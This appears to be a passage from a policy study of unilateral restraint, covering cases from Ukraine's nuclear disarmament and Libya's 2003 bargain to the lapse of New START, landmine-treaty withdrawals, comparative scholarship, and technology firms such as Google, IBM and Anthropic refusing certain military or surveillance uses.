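When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, along with many short-range ones. It had declared in 1990 that it would not have nuclear weapons, but then spent two years bargaining over the terms, and its relations with Washington suffered. In December 1994 it joined the NPT. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

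American negotiators insisted on calling these promises "assurances" because a "guarantee" would have implied that the United States would fight for Ukraine. None of the three powers gave up any weapons in exchange.

Ukraine's standing rose quickly. By the late 1990s it was one of the largest recipients of American aid, and in 1997 it signed a partnership charter with NATO. In *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), the historian Mariana Budjeryn stresses that Ukraine's leaders wanted the country to join the international community in good standing, which would have been very difficult if it had kept the weapons. She adds that Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine was giving up the chance to gain a working arsenal rather than one it already had.

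Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Days before that invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky said in Munich that Ukraine had neither nuclear weapons nor the security it had been promised in exchange for them. Bill Clinton, who had signed the Budapest Memorandum as American president, said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in the war because he had persuaded Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons. In 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry called the memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness".

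This criticism concerns Ukraine's judgement, since nobody doubts that it disarmed sincerely and completely. Russia damaged its reputation for honesty by breaking a signed promise. The United States and Britain also lost some trust among Ukrainians, though they had promised much less than an alliance.

Some critics saw the danger in advance, including the American political scientist John Mearsheimer, who argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed a nuclear deterrent against Russia. But if Ukraine had kept the warheads, it would probably have lost most of the aid and friendship it received in the 1990s, and Russia might have attacked before Ukraine could gain control of them.

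Kazakhstan gave up its Soviet warheads in return for assurances similar to Ukraine's. Russia has not invaded it, and its government still treats disarmament as a source of national prestige. The United Nations marks 29 August, the day Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk test site, as a day against nuclear tests. Ukraine and Kazakhstan made much the same decision, and people now judge the two cases differently mainly because Russia invaded Ukraine twenty years later.

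### Libya's bargain and the lesson of 2011

Libya gave up less than South Africa or Ukraine. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government said it would dismantle its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but was still years from having a weapon.

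Libya's rewards for disarming came quickly. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, visited within months, and in 2006 the United States restored full diplomatic relations. The UN General Assembly then elected Libya to the Security Council for 2008 and 2009. Libya's agreement to compensate the families of those killed in the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing also contributed to this change in treatment.

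In March 2011 the United States, Britain, France and other countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces to protect civilians during an uprising. Rebels killed him that October. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 bargain had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West.

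Both governments had reasons to favour this lesson. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so Libya's fate gave it a new argument for an existing policy. Western officials could answer that they had never promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm cares more about whether he will be attacked afterwards than about the stated reason for an attack.

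The case fits what Patell and Guest call a type shift, in which new leaders or new aims make an earlier show of goodwill a poor guide to later behavior. By 2011, Blair and President George W. Bush had left office. In 2018, John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea. North Korean officials responded angrily and threatened to cancel a planned summit.

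South Africa's decision has not been reassessed in this way, partly because nobody has seriously threatened the country since it disarmed. The Cuban troops who had fought South African forces in Angola were already leaving when de Klerk gave up the weapons.

### Why India's test pause earned more than Pakistan's

India and Pakistan kept their nuclear weapons but stopped testing them. Each carried out tests in May 1998 and announced a moratorium within weeks. Neither got much credit at first, because the UN Security Council had just condemned the tests and the United States had imposed sanctions over them.

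The two moratoria have now lasted 28 years. Rabia Akhtar, writing in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, points out that they have survived repeated crises without a binding agreement on testing, and that both countries have kept modernising their arsenals. In her view, such steps help by buying time and making each side more predictable, even if they never lead to a treaty.

India eventually gained something from its pause in testing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, had barred most nuclear trade with countries that did not accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. In 2005 the Bush administration agreed to seek an exception for India. The group decides by consensus, and in 2008 members including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand withheld their agreement because they wanted trade to end if India tested again.

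On 5 September 2008 India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reaffirmed the country's voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group approved India's exemption from its trade rules the next day and listed the moratorium among the commitments it had taken into account. The decision did not require trade to end automatically if India tested again. The voluntary pledge therefore helped satisfy governments that had wanted a binding condition.

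Pakistan had stopped testing for just as long and got no such exemption. Many governments distrusted it after Khan's sales to Libya, North Korea and Iran came to light. The United States saw India as a large market and a possible counterweight to China. India's moratorium made the exemption easier to defend, but Washington asked for it because of these commercial and strategic interests.

In 2016 Pakistan offered to turn the two moratoria into a binding agreement between the two countries. India did not take up the offer.

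### The American test moratorium under Trump

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium. In late October 2025, President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes.

The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the global moratorium on nuclear testing, replied in *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) that the United States would need at least 36 months to resume contained underground tests. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, repeated a warning that Russia would test if others did so first, according to PBS's *Trump appears to suggest the U.S. will resume testing nuclear weapons*. The Arms Control Association reported that on 31 October the United States, which had not resumed testing, cast the only vote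 against an annual UN resolution supporting the moratorium, which it had never done before.

Trump's post did not specify what kind of test he meant. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, later concluded that his administration intended tests comparable to those it believes Russia and China have carried out. Russia and China say they have kept to the moratorium.

The United States has announced no nuclear explosion since the post. It set off an underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 using chemical explosives, and NNSA (2026), the agency that manages American nuclear weapons, said the blast would improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the blast imitated a "decoupled" test, which a country muffles by setting off the bomb in a large underground space.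 China is the main country suspected of conducting such tests.

As in 1961, a testing pause without full inspections leaves each side free to accuse the other of cheating. The United States would probably face less blame for resuming tests if it could show that China has tested in secret.

### The anti-satellite pledge and who joined it

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind.

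| Response to the American pledge | Count |
|---|---|
| UN General Assembly vote on the idea, December 2022 | 155 for, 9 against, 9 abstentions |
| States that had made the pledge by the end of 2023, including the United States | 37 |
| States among those 37 that had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile | 1 |
| Companies that endorsed such pledges | 54, in 17 countries |

Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites with missiles, so the 36 states that joined the United States in making the pledge gave up something they had never shown they could do. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. The 36 states' support can make future tests more embarrassing, but it has not restrained any of these three countries.

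The companies also gave up nothing by supporting the pledge, since none of them planned to shoot down satellites and many would lose money if debris hit their own. Sarah Erickson, who reports the company figures in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, still thinks industry support makes the pledge more legitimate and better prepares other countries to adopt it.

Russia and China objected that the pledge would let the United States keep and improve its anti-satellite weapons. The US Navy had already destroyed a satellite with a ship-launched missile in 2008, so the United States had less need to test again. Russia and China preferred their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States had long criticised that draft because it would not stop countries from building ground-based anti-satellite missiles.

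Tong Zhao, another contributor to the annex, thinks that Moscow and Beijing now resist a sensible proposal more if it comes from Washington than if it comes from a third country. This is reactive devaluation between governments. Zhao suggests that Washington should accept the role of "unsung hero" and let other countries, particularly in the Global South, lead such campaigns. That would be difficult for a government that hopes restraint will improve its reputation.

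In 2025, Italy proposed that states consider making the American pledge legally binding. Russia has been more persistent in promoting a rival pledge, not to be the first to place weapons in space. It has put this pledge to a UN vote every year since 2014, and two more states joined in 2025. Supporters of the American pledge have obtained only one resolution.

### Why NATO gave Russia's missile moratorium no credit

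The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In February 2019 the United States announced that it would withdraw, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. Vladimir Putin responded that Russia would not deploy missiles of these ranges in any region until American ones appeared there.

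NATO governments believed the 9M729 missile was already in service, so they thought Putin was promising not to deploy a missile he had already deployed. If they had accepted the offer and kept their own missiles out of Europe, only Russia would have had such missiles there. NATO said the proposal was not credible.

Russia maintained that the 9M729 could not fly far enough to break the treaty. In January 2019 it invited foreign officials to see the missile, but most NATO governments seem to have ignored the event. Officials could not have determined the missile's range by looking at it parked. In October 2020 Putin offered mutual inspections, which might have been more convincing, but the United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022.

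One NATO leader, the French president Emmanuel Macron, was more receptive. In November 2019 he said he had not accepted the moratorium but did not want to dismiss it as a basis for talks.

Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian missile specialist, defends the moratorium in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study. He argues that it slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, and that Russia made no significant deployments before mid-2025. NATO governments would dispute the second claim because they counted the 9M729. Stefanovich also excludes the Oreshnik ballistic missile that Russia fired at Ukraine in November 2024, because he regards the attack as a test under battle conditions. He acknowledges the objection that Russia may have held back only because it could not build enough missiles.

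Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025, and its Oreshnik missiles entered service in Belarus that December. By then the United States had developed missiles in this range and deployed some temporarily, so Moscow could claim that Washington had broken the condition first. There were no agreed inspections, so neither government had to accept the other's account.

### The limits that outlived New START

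New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with 800 launchers in all. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me".

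Trump never replied formally. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that he called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty on the day New START expired. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. A few days later Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" and that the matter was in Trump's hands (Libertarian Institute, *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia to Continue Compliance*, 2026).

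In March Stefanovich thought both countries were still more or less observing the limits. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The American government later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded it for parts of 2024.

Grey Dynamics' *Signal and Substance* cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate that Russia had 1,796 deployed long-range warheads in 2026. This does not prove that Russia broke its pledge, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead, while the federation counts the weapons stored at bomber bases. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* estimates that Russia's whole arsenal grew slightly to about 4,400 warheads, but the treaty never limited the total.

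Weaver (2026) opposed Putin's offer in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, counting at least nine arms control agreements that Russia had violated under Putin. Another opponent, Thomas Wright, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told RFE/RL that the treaty was a "zombie extension" after 2023 and that the United States should not simply have gone on observing the limits. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, wrote that Trump had made the right decision.

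China's growing arsenal would have been a problem even if Washington had trusted Putin. In Senate testimony quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control*, a witness named Richard argued that the limits prevented the United States from responding to it. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, told senators that China's buildup was a reason to accept the limits. Russia could quickly add warheads to its existing missiles, and she did not want the United States to face that while it was dealing with China.

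China urged the United States to respond positively to Putin's offer and called Washington the "culprit" in the arms race, but refused to join disarmament talks itself. Praising the offer let China criticise the United States without limiting its own arsenal.

Putin's offer has not produced negotiations. By August 2026, Moscow saw no sense in making further proposals, according to a source cited in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In September, Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). Russia's military allies also regretted the failure of its proposal, according to *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Their support is weak evidence that the offer improved Russia's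 reputation.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date. They announced no arms control negotiations (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin's original offer expires in February 2027.

### Five countries take back a promise on landmines

In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Russia, their most threatening neighbour, had never joined and was using these mines in Ukraine, so staying in the treaty meant doing without a weapon that Russia had. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities.

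| Country | Votes for leaving | Votes against | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66 | 14 | December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107 | 0 | December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81 | 1 | December 2025 |
| Finland | 157 | 18 | January 2026 |
| Poland (lower house) | 413 | 15 | February 2026 |

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines all criticised the withdrawals. Norway, which also borders Russia, regretted Finland's decision and stayed in the treaty. The five governments evidently took such criticism seriously enough to answer it with promises to use mines responsibly and protect civilians.

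There is little sign that leaving has done them much harm. Members may withdraw from the treaty with six months' notice and no penalty. Their NATO allies did not punish them, and the most powerful ally, the United States, has never joined. The votes in parliament suggest that politicians did not expect to lose support at home either, although theories of audience costs predict that leaders suffer for breaking commitments. Voters could see that Russia had become more dangerous since their countries joined.

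The withdrawals may damage the ban more than the countries that left. In July 2025 Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a member's withdrawal take effect while that member is at war, and several other members objected. Countries may also be less likely to trust the next humanitarian promise a frightened state makes, but it is too early to see whether this has happened.

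Finland's clearest cost is financial, because it had destroyed more than a million mines by the end of 2015 and would have to pay to replace any it now wants.

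## Studies that compare cases of unilateral restraint

Supporters of unilateral restraint can cite Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, and opponents can cite Libya, but neither example is strong evidence because several things changed at once in each case. Amitai Etzioni relied only on the events of 1963 when he argued that Kennedy's experiment had succeeded. Since the 1980s, some scholars have compared several cases to find conditions that recur when restraint works, and others have searched large numbers of news reports for patterns. They reach different conclusions partly because they define success differently.

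### Rose's six American initiatives

*U.S. Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (Rose, 1988) compares six occasions on which the United States held back from testing, producing or deploying a weapon in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same. Some of these initiatives succeeded and some failed, so a researcher can check whether a supposed cause of success was also present in the failures. If presidents had given Moscow private notice every time, for example, notice could not explain why only some initiatives worked.

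Rose drew his hypotheses from earlier theories. Some concern the bargaining itself, and others concern what the Soviet Union stood to gain or lose militarily, politically and economically by reciprocating. The rest concern Soviet domestic politics and the international situation. In this framework, the Soviet Union could decline to match a carefully presented initiative because doing so would hurt its armed forces, or match a clumsy one because it already wanted to save the money.

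Success here means Soviet restraint, which does not necessarily indicate Soviet respect. A government can match a gesture while thinking badly of whoever made it, as Eisenhower did in 1958.

A later article, *Single-Shot, Conditional Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (Rose 1992), again drew lessons from six cases. The initiatives it studied were conditional, and conditional restraint is easier to defend at home. Each was also a single step, so the cases cannot test Charles Osgood's GRIT plan, which relied on a series of steps.

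### Measuring cooperation from the news

In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman studied relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China over some forty years. They used events data rather than picking famous initiatives. Researchers create events data by recording from news reports who did what to whom. They then categorize and score each act, with military attacks at the hostile end and acts such as giving aid at the friendly end. Adding up the scores for each week or month shows how one government's treatment of another changed over time.

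Researchers can then estimate how much a government's conduct depends on its own habits and how much on what the other side has just done. A simplified version of the calculation is

*S*(this month) = *a* × *S*(last month) + *b* × *U*(last month),

where *S* is Soviet cooperation towards the United States and *U* is American cooperation towards the Soviet Union. The number *a* measures habit. If *b* is positive, the Soviet Union reciprocates. If *b* is negative, it becomes more hostile when the United States is friendlier.

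Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, and the United States raises its cooperation by 10 points. If the increase lasts only one month, Soviet cooperation rises by 2 points the next month, and the effect then halves every month. If the increase is permanent, the Soviet response grows from 2 points to 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. In this invented example, anyone who judged the policy by the first month's response would see only half of its eventual effect.

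Game theorists, psychologists and statistical researchers had all recommended that governments take cooperative initiatives and respond in kind to each other's actions, but critics doubted that real governments behaved as the models assumed. Goldstein and Freeman found that the three powers did reciprocate, which supports the recommendation.

Later studies suggest that this pattern is common but not universal. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* examined 12 pairs of countries and found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs that were in sustained conflict. Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997), in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, studied the war in Bosnia week by week. They found reciprocity but also its reverse, which they call bullying and which the deterrence model predicts.

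Events data can miss continued restraint. The announcement of a test halt is news, but another month without an explosion usually isn't, so a government that keeps its promise may seem to be doing nothing. The scores also record what governments do, not what they think, so Goldstein and Freeman's judgement that Gorbachev's test halt improved the Soviet image in the West needs other evidence.

### The argument that rivals do not follow

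The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that supports nuclear modernisation, has published the fullest case against expecting reciprocation. In *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) reviewed American nuclear and missile defence policy since the late 1960s and interviewed former officials. They disputed Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's 1967 claim that a nuclear buildup on one side necessarily triggers a reaction on the other. Many people have concluded from this claim that if the United States stopped building, its rivals would stop too. The study found virtually no evidence for that.

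The authors accept that rivals pay attention to each other's forces, but they think governments buy weapons mainly to serve their own political aims, under pressure from their own institutions. They cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which found that the Soviet Union responded to advances in American technology but that the size of its arsenal depended mostly on its arms industry's need for steady production. Many of the officials they interviewed quoted Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

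Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, takes the argument back to the British and German naval race, which she blames on German ambitions, and forward to the present. The main American cases in the two studies are these:

| American decision | What followed, according to the institute's authors | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Limit missile defences, 1972 | The largest Soviet increase in offensive nuclear weapons | Treaty |
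| Limit the accuracy and power of land-based missiles, 1970s | Soviet missiles that threatened American ones by the early 1980s | Unilateral restraint |
| Withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Russia kept almost all its types of such weapons | Unilateral restraint |
| Stop nuclear tests, 1992 | Tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea, and suspected small ones by Russia and China | Unilateral restraint |
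| Leave the 1972 missile defence treaty, 2002 | A treaty with Russia that cut both sides' deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 | End of restraint |

The best evidence that Moscow exploited American restraint is a statement by General Nikolai Detinov, who worked on Soviet arms control policy. He said the American push for the 1972 treaty had been a "pleasant surprise" because it left Moscow more money for long-range missiles.

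Dodge went further in an earlier article, *History Shows U.S. Nuclear Restraint Is a One-Way Street* (2020), arguing that unilateral restraint tends to make rivals compete harder in whatever area the United States has left open. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals follow their own goals whatever Washington does. Both can be true if a rival's goals stay the same while American restraint makes them easier to pursue, as Detinov's remark suggests. The rival is then still reacting to American policy, but not in the way supporters of restraint had hoped.

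*Defense Games and Arms Races* (Holmes 2009) describes a simulation by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, that had a similar result. Experts played nuclear powers. In most cases, when the United States held back, a majority of the states built as many nuclear weapons as they could afford. When it took its forces off alert, three of the seven put theirs on alert. The game shows how the invited experts expected governments to behave, which is weaker evidence than how governments have behaved.

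### How strong are the institute's cases?

The 1972 treaty limited Soviet missile defences as well as American ones, so it is a poor test of unilateral restraint. American restraint in the 1970s was also partial. From 1970 the United States fitted many of its missiles with several warheads each, and a Soviet planner who counted warheads would have seen a rapid buildup. Dodge acknowledges that some scholars think Washington kept seeking nuclear superiority in those years.

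The 1992 test halt is a fairer example, but Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests the year before, and this prompted the American legislation. The United States was therefore matching a rival, which is the behaviour the institute's authors say they cannot find in others. The cuts agreed in 2002 are weak evidence that American firmness produces Russian restraint. Dodge herself attributes Russia's reductions in the 1990s to economic collapse, and Russia was still much poorer than the United States in 2002.

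None of the people interviewed for the 2021 study, including officials who had served under presidents of both parties, agreed that the United States was driving a new arms race. But former American officials can speak more reliably about what Washington expected than about why Moscow built its weapons.

Trachtenberg and colleagues also quote an official history of the arms competition, written for the Pentagon and dated 1981, which found "complex patterns of mutual influence". It rejected sweeping generalisations about action and reaction and, in the same sentence, about "inexorable Soviet designs". The second warning applies to anyone who explains the Soviet buildup mainly by Soviet ambition.

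Despite these weaknesses, the institute's authors make a good case that American restraint has not reliably led rivals to hold back. A government that depends on rivals doing so is taking a serious risk.

### Going unmatched and losing reputation

A rival's refusal to reciprocate does not show that the rival or anyone else thinks less of the state that held back. The United States did not match Gorbachev's test halt, but the halt improved the Soviet image among Western publics. The Soviet Union did not match Carter's cancellation of the B-1 bomber, and the criticism he received for it came mostly from Americans. To show that restraint had damaged America's reputation abroad, a researcher would need evidence of what foreign governments believed, such as a Soviet paper predicting that Washington would give way in the next crisis because it had given up a weapon. Detinov's pleasant surprise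 shows that he saw an opportunity, but it does not show that he thought the Americans were weak.

Dodge does make one claim of this kind, that Washington's decision to keep observing New START after Russia had violated it probably reinforced Moscow's low opinion of American willingness to respond. The claim is plausible, but she infers it from American conduct, without Russian records of how Moscow interpreted that conduct.

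Her other main worry is that the United States now has too few short-range nuclear weapons to reassure its allies. In Daryl Press's terms, that is a loss of power. It would matter even if every ally admired the decision to give the weapons up, because a good reputation does little to reassure a government that thinks it could lose a war.

### UNIDIR's comparison of three initiatives

In a 2026 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Bidgood and Revill compared the American renunciation of biological weapons, Gorbachev's test halt and Bush's nuclear cuts, and looked for differences that might explain the results.

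| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet test halt, 1985 | American nuclear cuts, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice to the rival** | Apparently none | A letter the day before | A briefing and a telephone call the same day |
| **Weapons development** | Small American stock of doubtful value | American buildup under way, Soviet one slowing | Both buildups largely complete |
| **Relations** | Hostile, with nuclear talks just beginning | Improving but still suspicious | Close |
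| **First response** | Signs of a change in Soviet policy after about nine months | No matching halt | Similar Soviet cuts after eight days |

They concluded that restraint is more likely to draw a matching response when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation. In 1985 an equal halt would have interrupted more American work than Soviet work, whereas by 1991 neither side had much left to interrupt. Similarly, according to an article from the Arms Control Association, parallel unilateral steps by the United States and Russia might speed up cuts in offensive weapons but probably could not settle the dispute over missile defences, where the two governments wanted different things.

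Bidgood and Revill also recommend telling the rival privately before going public. Their cases suggest that discussing the plan with the rival matters more than giving long notice. Gorbachev gave more notice than Bush, but Bush discussed his plan with the other side. Bush and Gorbachev had also known each other since 1985, when Gorbachev was new in office and most of Reagan's officials knew little about him. A leader's personal record may therefore affect how a rival interprets restraint, even when the weapons are the same.

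Their advice to choose steps that are costly and hard to reverse has less support in the three cases. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers thought nearly useless, and Bush began by bringing weapons home, which he could have reversed. Gorbachev went nineteen months without testing, giving up more the longer he held off, and Reagan still refused to join him. The advice fits the theory of costly signals, but none of these cases is a good test of it.

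Bidgood and Revill say that unilateral steps may be needed when governments distrust each other too much to negotiate, but they also conclude that a rival will interpret such steps correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists. This is a problem for supporters of restraint, because it may be most convincing between governments that trust each other enough to negotiate and therefore need it least. A government in a hostile relationship can still gain from holding back if the step saves money or removes a danger, as long as it does not expect gratitude from its rival.

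They also found that results tend to come late and in unexpected forms. States signed the biological weapons treaty nearly two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and Gorbachev's halt led to work on verification instead of a ban. A president who expects foreign approval before the next election could be disappointed by a policy that eventually works.

Bidgood and Revill present these conclusions as hypotheses and warn that three cases cannot support general rules. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them. The successful cuts of 1991 differed from the test halt of 1985 in nearly every way that might matter, so nobody can tell which difference was decisive. In 1969, Nixon apparently gave Moscow no notice and a treaty still followed, so private notice cannot be essential to reaching an agreement.

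### Restraint that never enters the record

All these researchers could study only restraint that somebody noticed. An announced moratorium leads to speeches, foreign replies and intelligence reports, but a committee that quietly drops a weapon at the design stage may leave only one page in a closed archive. Rivals may never learn that there was anything to reciprocate. Such decisions can't earn much credit or blame abroad, so studies of famous initiatives probably overstate how strongly audiences react to restraint in general.

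The choice among known cases also affects the findings. The institute's 2021 study focuses on changes in American policy that critics said would start an arms race, so it largely records predictions that its authors consider wrong. Bidgood and Revill chose initiatives by the two superpowers. In the annex to their study, Rabia Akhtar suggests adding South Africa, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Observers may judge a medium-sized power's restraint differently because it changes the military balance less and gives rivals less reason to suspect a trick.

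Even a well-documented case can count as a success or a failure, depending on whose aims the researcher uses. Bush wanted to make Soviet weapons safer after the attempted coup of August 1991. Gorbachev wanted to save money and, according to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, to raise his standing with Bush while he was in political danger at home. He also proposed talks on a binding treaty on short-range weapons, with verification. Washington was not prepared to hold those talks, so judged by that aim, the United States failed to reciprocate.

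Judgements of restraint also depend on when they are made. In late 1991 the quick Soviet reply made Bush's initiative look like a triumph. In 2026, when Russia had many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States, Dodge described the initiative as unreciprocated. Koch's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* is more cautious, reporting that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994 but that the extent of the Soviet and Russian cuts "remains uncertain".

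## Firms that refuse certain uses of their technology

The comparative studies deal with states that held back from building, testing or deploying a weapon. A technology firm can instead develop its product as fast as it likes and refuse only certain uses of it, as Google did in 2018 when it decided to stop helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage.

A firm that refuses certain uses of its technology loses particular customers but keeps its engineers, its research and its position in the race. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, a lab that slows down improves its rivals' chances of winning the prize. Turning away one buyer gives rivals only that buyer's money. Refusal is also easier to see than a slowdown, because the rejected customer knows about it at once and may say so in public, whereas outsiders can rarely tell whether a laboratory has slowed its research on purpose.

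A customer refused by a firm has a grievance, as do states to which suppliers refuse to sell. If the customer is a government, it can do much more than switch suppliers. It can usually switch suppliers too, so a refusal may change who supplies a technology without preventing its use.

### Google's weapons pledge

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used machine learning to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. Google joined without announcing it, and journalists revealed its role in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

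The protesting staff and campaigners against autonomous weapons welcomed Google's decision. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that American firms were eager to work in China but reluctant to help their own military. Google had made itself more vulnerable to this charge of inconsistency by opening an AI research centre in Beijing the year before.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google moved back towards military work, and in 2022 it won a share of a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025, less than seven years after making them, it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Two of its executives said that democracies should lead in developing AI. Human rights groups objected, but there was no revolt on the scale of 2018. Google had fired dozens of employees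 in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, so staff had reason to think that protest had become riskier.

### IBM and facial recognition

In June 2020, two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. It said it opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Joy Buolamwini, whose research had shown that IBM's system made far more errors with darker-skinned women, praised the decision.

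Within three days of IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its own system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law regulating it. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely. However, protests in American cities were putting pressure on all three firms, so IBM's example may have had little influence on the other two.

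Sceptics pointed out that IBM earned little from facial recognition and so, like Nixon in 1969, gave up little. In 2023 journalists reported that IBM had agreed to build a biometric system for the British government that would include facial matching. IBM said the system was not mass surveillance and did not break its promise. Police forces could still buy facial recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI.

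### Anthropic's refusal, day by day

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had larger consequences than either of these. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

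On Tuesday 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on Friday to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to do so.

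Amodei refused on Thursday, and his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that AI could combine legally purchased records of people's movements and web browsing into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. He thought current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle. He pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. That same week, Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development, so it was not becoming more cautious in every respect.

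At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to comply. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the firm of "arrogance and betrayal" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that no amount of intimidation would change its position and that it would go to court.

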